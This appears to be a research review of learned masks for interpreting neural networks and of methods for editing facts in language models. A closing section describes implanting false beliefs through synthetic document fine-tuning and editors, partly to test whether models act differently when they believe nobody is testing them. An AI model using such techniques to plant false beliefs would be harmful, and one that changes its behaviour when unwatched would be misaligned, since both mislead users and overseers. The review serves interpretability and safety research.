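
The learned vector, or baseline, is there because replacing a token with zeros assumes that zeros carry no information, which may be false for a given model. The classifier and the baseline train together on many examples, with this objective:

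minimise Σ (number of open gates), subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m for every x

D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and m is the margin the researcher allows. In practice, training minimises the number of open gates plus λ(D − m), where the weight λ rises when D exceeds m and falls when D is below it. (De Cao, Aziz and Titov later used a similar constrained objective in their fact editor.) A token stays only if it isn't marked for removal at any layer up to a chosen cut-off. By raising the cut-off, a researcher can see at what depth the model has enough information to do without each token.

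Predicting the gates from hidden states is the main difference from erasure, and a small counting task shows why it matters. A model is given a sequence of digits, such as 8 8 3 1 3 9, and must answer whether there are more 8s than 1s. Erasure keeps a single 8, because the model still answers yes when given only that digit. But one 8 isn't enough to determine the answer for the full sequence, and the model gets over 99% of test sequences right, so it must be counting both digits. De Cao and colleagues called this hindsight bias, because the search uses the final answer to discard inputs that the model needed to reach it.

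DiffMask can't do this as easily, because its gates depend on what the model has computed by a given layer. DiffMask kept all six digits at the first layer, which represents each digit without the question. One layer later, after the model had combined the digits with the question, it kept only the 8s and the 1s.

The researchers made the model small enough to work out the correct attribution. Its hidden states had only two dimensions, and a plot showed the digits in the question clearly separated from the others. The correct attribution therefore gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1. DiffMask's average divergence from it was 0.01, compared with 0.88 to 1.32 for three rival methods, including Integrated Gradients. (The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.)

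Another experiment tested only how well the gates train. For a sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, the researchers could find the smallest sufficient subset by exhaustive search. They fitted separate gates to each sentence, without using hidden states, and reached the optimum 33% of the time, against 9% for REINFORCE. This optimum is the subset that erasure would select, so it has the same hindsight bias. The result is good evidence that Hard Concrete gates work as a search method, but it doesn't test whether DiffMask is faithful.

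On real tasks, nobody knows the correct attribution, so the evidence is less direct. In one example, a version of BERT read a short passage to find where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Exact erasure discarded the question and kept little except the answer. DiffMask kept the question, the verb "practice" and the names that could have been answers, and it dropped the name of a hotel only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. In a sentiment model, the markers at the start and end of the text were unnecessary as inputs, but the hidden states at those positions were the most important. The model seems to use those positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

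### From edges to single neurons

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, extended the idea to graph neural networks. Their method, GraphMask, puts a gate on every edge in every layer. It predicts each gate from the two nodes and the message that passes between them, all of which are available in the model at that point.

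They also ran the clearest test of hindsight bias. The model had to determine whether a graph contained more edges of one colour than another, so the correct explanation was every edge of those two colours. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen edges that were correct with the share of correct edges that were chosen.

| Method | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| GraphMask, gates predicted by a shared rule | 99.4 |
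| Integrated Gradients | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each example | 41.2 |
| Erasure search | 28.6 |

The two versions of GraphMask use the same kind of gate and the same objective, so their results differ because only one learns a rule for setting the gates across many examples. The other, which fits the gates to each example separately, found subsets that preserved the model's answers perfectly but missed most of what the model used.

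The same thing happened with De Cao's question-answering model, Entity-GCN. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, mostly in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. When the researchers fitted gates to each example separately, 91% of the surviving edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom one. These per-example masks had removed most of the more important layer, since removing the whole bottom layer cut accuracy by 26% and removing the top layer cut it by 7%.

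De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used masks to change a model's behaviour instead of preserving it. They looked for a few neurons in a recurrent language model whose values could be changed to switch its preferred verb between singular and plural. The mask selected the neurons, and the learned baseline, previously a neutral filler, supplied the new values. An extra term in the loss discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. Changing about five of the 1,300 neurons at the subject of the sentence switched the verb in 89% of cases. A similar intervention switched the pronoun for people with a stated profession between "he" and "she" in 96% of cases.

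When they applied the change at every word instead, they found two units that Lakretz and colleagues had already identified by switching off neurons one at a time. The chosen set varied across 25 runs, with three units appearing every time and three others appearing in between 32% and 56% of runs. Some of the neurons were evidently interchangeable, so a single run gives only one of the sets that work.

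### Subnetwork probing and automated circuit discovery

The masks that circuit researchers adopted came by a different route. Voita and Titov had turned to description length because a probe can learn a task by itself, and Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tackled the same problem in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. (Steven Cao is a different person from Nicola De Cao.) They set some of BERT's own weights to zero, rather than adding a probe with a hidden layer, and checked whether what was left could do the task with a simple output layer. At finding names in text, this subnetwork scored 87.9%, against 84.8% for an ordinary probe. On a BERT with random weights it scored 30.8%, against 53.3%, so it was much less able to learn the task from scratch.

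Cao and colleagues compared the complexity of subnetwork probes and ordinary probes in bits, an idea they credit to Voita and Titov. Each gate counts as one bit. With 72 gates, one for each large weight matrix, subnetworks did well at part-of-speech tagging and parsing, whereas the ordinary probe was already much less accurate when limited to about 20,000 bits. Cao and colleagues took the masks from Louizos and colleagues and from research on pruning, and they cite none of the papers on masks from Titov's group. Pruning researchers learned masks for other purposes. In 2018, for example, Mallya and colleagues adapted an image classifier to new tasks by learning which of its weights to switch off. Csordás and colleagues also masked weights in 2021, to find out whether networks divide into modules with separate functions.

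Subnetwork probing entered circuit research as a baseline in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In that paper, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues aimed to automate the long series of patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the value on each connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. They used it to study how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

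To compare ACDC with subnetwork probing, Conmy et al. removed the older method's probe, trained the mask to keep the model's output the same, and replaced masked components with values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. These changes brought it close to DiffMask, which also preserves the original output and avoids zeros. Conmy et al. credit Louizos et al. and Cao et al. for learned masks and don't cite DiffMask, so they probably arrived at a similar design independently. ACDC did better than the adapted method on three of the five known circuits, though both methods were sensitive to their settings.

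Subnetwork probing has stayed in use. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compares its method with subnetwork probing, following Conmy and colleagues' setup. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing with the same Hard Concrete formula and values of γ and ζ.

A learned mask may find a subset that works without being the one the model uses, and GraphMask's results show that this happens when researchers fit a mask to a single example. Circuit researchers usually fit one mask to a whole dataset. This rules out the simplest kind of hindsight bias, because the position of a convenient 8 changes from one sequence to the next, but it doesn't prevent every error. Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on networks whose parameters they had reset. All the methods matched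 the output better on trained networks, but subnetwork probing made some progress on the reset ones too, especially when it replaced components with zeros. They concluded that it was somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Repeating the search with different random seeds and running it on a reset network are easy ways to catch such errors, and a convincing circuit should pass both tests.

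### Matryoshka Attribution

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) brought the two lines of work together. They list DiffMask, subnetwork probing and Csordás and colleagues' paper as earlier uses of masks to interpret networks, and Voita and colleagues' paper among those that used masks to prune language models. They trace the gates that many of these methods share to Louizos and colleagues.

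Arora and colleagues also compared their method with two more recent ones. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns Hard Concrete masks with a penalty on the number of open gates. The version Arora and colleagues tested masks components instead of the connections between them. The other method, differential binary masking, passes a learned score through a sigmoid and gradually lowers the temperature, which pushes each gate towards fully on or off.

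Arora and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty and approximate gradients in earlier mask learning make training unstable and hard to tune. They also object that each mask has only one level of sparsity, so a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to train a new mask for each. In their tests, covering the full range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation with the older methods as with their own.

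To fix this, Arora and colleagues train for every circuit size at once. At each training step, they draw a random budget k and set each component's gate to sigmoid(score + c), choosing c so that the gates add up to k. They fill the closed part of each gate with values from a contrasting prompt, and adjust the scores so that the model still prefers its original answer. A larger budget opens every gate further, so each small circuit sits inside the larger ones, and one run ranks all the components. They use no sparsity penalty and no random gates, and so abandon the device that first made learned masks practical.

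Matryoshka Attribution has the highest circuit-finding score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Mueller and colleagues released the benchmark in 2025. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The benchmark patches everything outside a circuit and measures how much more likely the model still makes the correct answer than the contrasting one. This measure is scaled so that the fully patched model gets 0 and the intact model gets 1. The score is the area under this measure as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the model to all of it.

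A circuit that matched the intact model's behaviour at every size would therefore score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the model does, perhaps because they omit components that normally suppress it. Conmy and colleagues had found that such searches tend to miss these components. The lead is an impressive optimisation result, but weak evidence that the model uses these circuits.

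Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score can go far above 1 and that large circuits dominate it. They added a second measure, which counts how often the circuit favors the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight, and their method also did well on it. They also found that rankings learned on one task carried over to related tasks, which would be surprising if the masks only reflected quirks of a single dataset.

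## What became of the idea of training a network to edit facts?

De Cao's sparse interventions could switch a verb from singular to plural, but only while someone was overwriting the chosen neurons. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) changed the model's parameters instead, so that the new behaviour would last. They wanted to correct a model's wrong or outdated facts without retraining it.

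### Changing one answer and nothing else

An edit starts with an input x, the model's current answer y and the desired answer a. The edited model should answer a to x and to paraphrases of x, and should answer everything else as it did before. De Cao and colleagues proposed four measures:

- Success rate is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer.
- Retain accuracy is the share of other inputs for which it keeps its original answer, right or wrong.
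- Equivalence accuracy is the share of paraphrases for which it gives the new answer.
- Performance deterioration is the proportion of its test accuracy that the model loses.

Retain accuracy can reveal damage that performance deterioration misses, because an edit may change one wrong answer to another. This happens easily with a weak model, and the question-answering model in their experiments answered only 22.1% of questions correctly.

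De Cao and colleagues name two precursors, both from 2020. Sinitsin and colleagues trained the original model so that a few steps of gradient descent could later edit it, which takes a lot of computation for a large pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on altered facts while limiting how far its weights could move. De Cao and colleagues objected that a tiny change in a network's weights can completely change its output, so the limit should apply to the outputs.

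### KnowledgeEditor

Their method, KnowledgeEditor, is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is a change to another network's parameters. It makes an edit in four steps:

1. A small recurrent network reads x, y and a and summarises them in one vector.
2. The model computes the gradient ∇W for each of its weight matrices W, which shows how changing each weight would affect the likelihood of the new answer.
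3. From the summary, the editor predicts four vectors (α, β, γ and δ) and one number (η) for each matrix.
4. It combines them into a change ΔW and adds this to W:

ΔW = sigmoid(η) · (softmax(α)γᵀ ⊙ ∇W + softmax(β)δᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The first term in the brackets rescales the gradient entry by entry, and the second adds a correction. The sigmoid is a gate that can leave a matrix almost unchanged. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, the editor predicts 3,073 numbers instead of 589,824. Without the gradient, training was about ten times slower on fact-checking and failed on question answering, according to an appendix to *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*.

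The training objective is:

minimise Σ L(θ′; x̂, a), subject to Σ KL(p(· | x′, θ) ‖ p(· | x′, θ′)) ≤ m

Here θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the edit. The first sum is the loss on the new answer, over x and any paraphrases x̂ available for training. The second measures how much the edit changes the model's output probabilities on other inputs x′, which the researchers sampled at each step. They reduced the margin m by a fifth whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of edits. Training the editor for question answering took about three days on four graphics processors, compared with three hours for the question-answering model. But once the editor is trained, each edit needs only one update.

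In the paper's example, a version of the language model BART gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek", and it gave the same answer to "How is Namibia's capital city called?", which the editor had not been given. It still gave Moscow as the capital of Russia, with almost the same score as before.

The table gives the main results for question answering, in percent. Equivalence accuracy is for automatically generated paraphrases.

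| Method | Success | Retained | Equivalence | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 | 4.50 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 | 0.41 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method, all layers | 80.65 | 95.56 | 76.41 | 0.35 |
| Hypernetwork, weights constrained | 99.10 | 46.66 | 97.16 | 9.22 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 | 0.11 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 | 0.17 |

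Fine-tuning all layers always made the model produce the new answer but changed about a third of its other answers. The fourth row is the best evidence for constraining outputs, because it uses the same hypernetwork but limits the weights instead. The edits were fairly easy, however, because the new answers came from the model's own lower-ranked guesses and so were already relatively likely outputs.

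De Cao and colleagues also suggested that the editor could serve as a probe, since the weights it changes might show which components control a fact. Its changes were concentrated in a few components, although the training objective did not encourage this. Most were to attention weights that determine which tokens a head draws from, especially in the bottom layer. This contrasted with claims that image classifiers memorise in their top layers, and Dankers and Titov later examined the difference directly.

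They called this analysis "very limited", and the caution was justified. The editor had 67 million parameters, compared with 139 million in the model it edited, so its changes may partly reflect what was easiest for it to learn. A powerful probe raises the same doubt. Even a reliable finding about where edits work would not show where the model stores the fact.

### MEND and the problem of scale

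Mitchell, Lin and colleagues borrowed the most from KnowledgeEditor in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). Their method, MEND, is also a hypernetwork that turns a gradient into an edit. Its training also uses KL divergence to keep other outputs from changing, but as a penalty instead of a fixed limit. They reused data and some trained models from De Cao and colleagues.

They changed how the hypernetwork handles the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input u and an error signal δ:

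∇W = δuᵀ

A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, but the two vectors have only 20,000 between them. MEND transforms the vectors and multiplies the results to get the edit. It doesn't need a separate network to read the text of the fact.

On the small BART model, KnowledgeEditor and MEND both had an edit success of 0.98, averaged over the edited question and its rephrasings. On four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor scored between 0.00 and 0.04 and MEND between 0.81 and 0.89. Mitchell and colleagues allowed every method to change only feed-forward weights in the last few layers, so KnowledgeEditor couldn't change the attention weights it had tended to change before. But it did well under the same restriction on BART and BERT, so the restriction probably doesn't explain its low scores on the larger models.

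Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, also built on learned editors, but described their task as updating a model's beliefs. They trained the editor to make several updates in a row and added measures of whether beliefs stay logically consistent. With their improved training objective, the editor could make about ten edits, whereas KnowledgeEditor had failed after a few. MEND could apply 125 edits to BART at once, but its edit success was only 0.67.

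### ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, kept the task and similar measures but dropped the trained editor. Their method, ROME, calculates an edit from a theory of how the model recalls facts. To find where recall happens, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal states.
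2. Run it again with random noise added to the name "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Restore one saved state at a time and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. The feed-forward parts contributed most there, with a peak effect of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

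ROME treats one of these feed-forward matrices as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the layer's internal activity for the subject, and a short optimisation finds a value v that makes the model state the new fact. ROME then computes the new matrix directly:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the memory returns the new fact. C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it in the formula gives the change that least disturbs other memories.

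Meng and colleagues also made the test harder. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability, and it tests whether an edit spills over to similar subjects. ROME's combined score was 89.2, compared with 57.9 for MEND and 52.2 for KnowledgeEditor. After KnowledgeEditor changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. Training KnowledgeEditor on CounterFact raised its success rate to 99.9%, but it then preserved the right answer for only 6.9% of similar subjects, probably because its training protects randomly chosen inputs, which seldom include close neighbours of the edited subject. Editors trained for zsRE, the older question-answering dataset that De Cao and colleagues had used, still handled paraphrases on that dataset better than ROME did.

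MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends ROME to thousands of facts. It solves for all the new facts together and spreads the change over several middle layers. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | New facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
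|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

KnowledgeEditor had mostly changed attention weights, especially in the bottom layer, whereas ROME and MEMIT changed feed-forward weights in the middle layers. MEND succeeded with feed-forward weights near the end of the network. These results don't directly contradict one another, because the models and methods differed, but they make it hard to treat a successful edit as proof of where a fact was stored.

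In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a network helps to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally change, yet ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

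Meng and colleagues had shown that edits carry over to paraphrases best, on average, when made in the middle layers that causal tracing identifies. That average is a reasonable guide to choosing one layer for every edit, but tracing an individual fact doesn't show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, with the same noise added to the subject. On that task, tracing results predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. They accept that tracing can reveal something about how models recall facts, but they object to using it to decide where to edit.

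### Where edits fail

The original measures test paraphrases, but changing one fact can also change others. If a company moves its headquarters to another country, the answers to questions about its local currency or time zone should change too. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023 to test such implications. They found that editing methods often missed them and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

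*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found a related weakness in ROME, which scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited sentence. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that reversal was a problem, because a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the statement that starts with Seattle, and changing both takes two edits.

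Editing can also remove facts that are still true of the past. When a new prime minister takes office, the old answer remains correct for earlier years, but the standard task requires the editor to replace it. Yin and colleagues reported in 2023 that edited models tended to lose such earlier facts. To address this, they edited in the old and new facts together, with their dates.

Repeated edits do more general damage, as ROME's score of 0.9% on unrelated facts shows. MEMIT avoids much of this damage when all the edits are available at once. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts each change to directions that shouldn't disturb existing knowledge. Other researchers leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in a separate memory. *HoReN* (2026) reports scores above 0.89 on all three of its editing measures after 50,000 zsRE edits, though its memory grows with every edit.

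Even single edits look better in tests than in use. Standard tests supply the correct earlier words of the answer as the model produces it, so one mistake can't lead to another. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared these tests with more realistic ones, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On zsRE, MEND's success fell from 0.967 in the standard test to 0.288 in the realistic one, ROME's from 0.964 to 0.741 and MEMIT's from 0.950 to 0.685. The standard test had concealed how much worse MEND, the learned editor, was than the other two.

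### Learned editors since MEND

Researchers have continued to develop hypernetwork editors, and the 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still treats them as a separate family. *Editing Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) is the closest to KnowledgeEditor. Its recurrent network takes the fact as input, and a hypernetwork uses the gradient to compute a change in weights. The change applies to a small added layer, not to the original model.

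Later designs are meant to handle many edits. *HiEdit* (2026) describes two, MALMEN (2024) and RLEdit (2025). MEND computes each edit separately and adds the results, so the edits can interfere with one another, whereas MALMEN produces one update that accounts for conflicts within a batch of edits. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train the hypernetwork over a sequence of edits, with a reward for both success and stability.

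*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) uses a hypernetwork to generate a new internal representation of an entity and substitutes it while the model runs, instead of changing the model's weights. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the hypernetwork takes up 64 megabytes however many edits it contains.

### Implanting beliefs for safety research

De Cao and colleagues warned in 2021 that malicious people could use their technique to put false knowledge into models. Safety researchers now put false knowledge into models themselves, for example to see whether a model still behaves well when it believes nobody is testing it. They have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge by replacing it with plausible falsehoods. For these purposes, the model has to act on the implanted belief in unfamiliar situations, not just repeat it.

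Their usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim is true, and the researchers train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts designed to be as convincing as possible. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it stuck to the claim when challenged. They also compared its internal representations of the claim with those of true statements.

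AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without creating a coherent belief. Prompting worked for related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. Models fine-tuned on documents usually passed all three tests, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

The comparison favoured fine-tuning on documents because Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant detailed stories, which they had to break into single sentences for AlphaEdit, while fine-tuning used 40,000 documents per claim. They also didn't test a learned editor. Still, safety researchers need to implant beliefs with many consequences, and AlphaEdit's failure on related tasks fits what RippleEdits had found with simpler facts.

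Fine-tuning on documents also has drawbacks. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models often recall an implanted fact when asked but ignore it in a task where it matters. Documents that resembled the task helped. Some models also lost general ability or ended their answers in gibberish, at rates of 2% to 10% for one 120-billion-parameter model. Anthropic still uses the technique, both in tests and in alignment training. In its experiments, training on documents in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, helped reduce misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

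Each new set of false facts also needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. Like KnowledgeEditor, this approach needs one long training stage, after which adding a fact takes little compute, but it adds facts without changing the weights. Their review of earlier methods covers prompting, fine-tuning, and locating and editing facts, but not learned editors, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

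They measured how often an 8-billion-parameter model acted on a new false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The model also remained better at telling real things from invented ones than models fine-tuned on a single fact. But it gave up its beliefs more easily when challenged, and early attempts to use it in alignment audits failed, partly because small models often acted as if they believed ordinary test prompts anyway.
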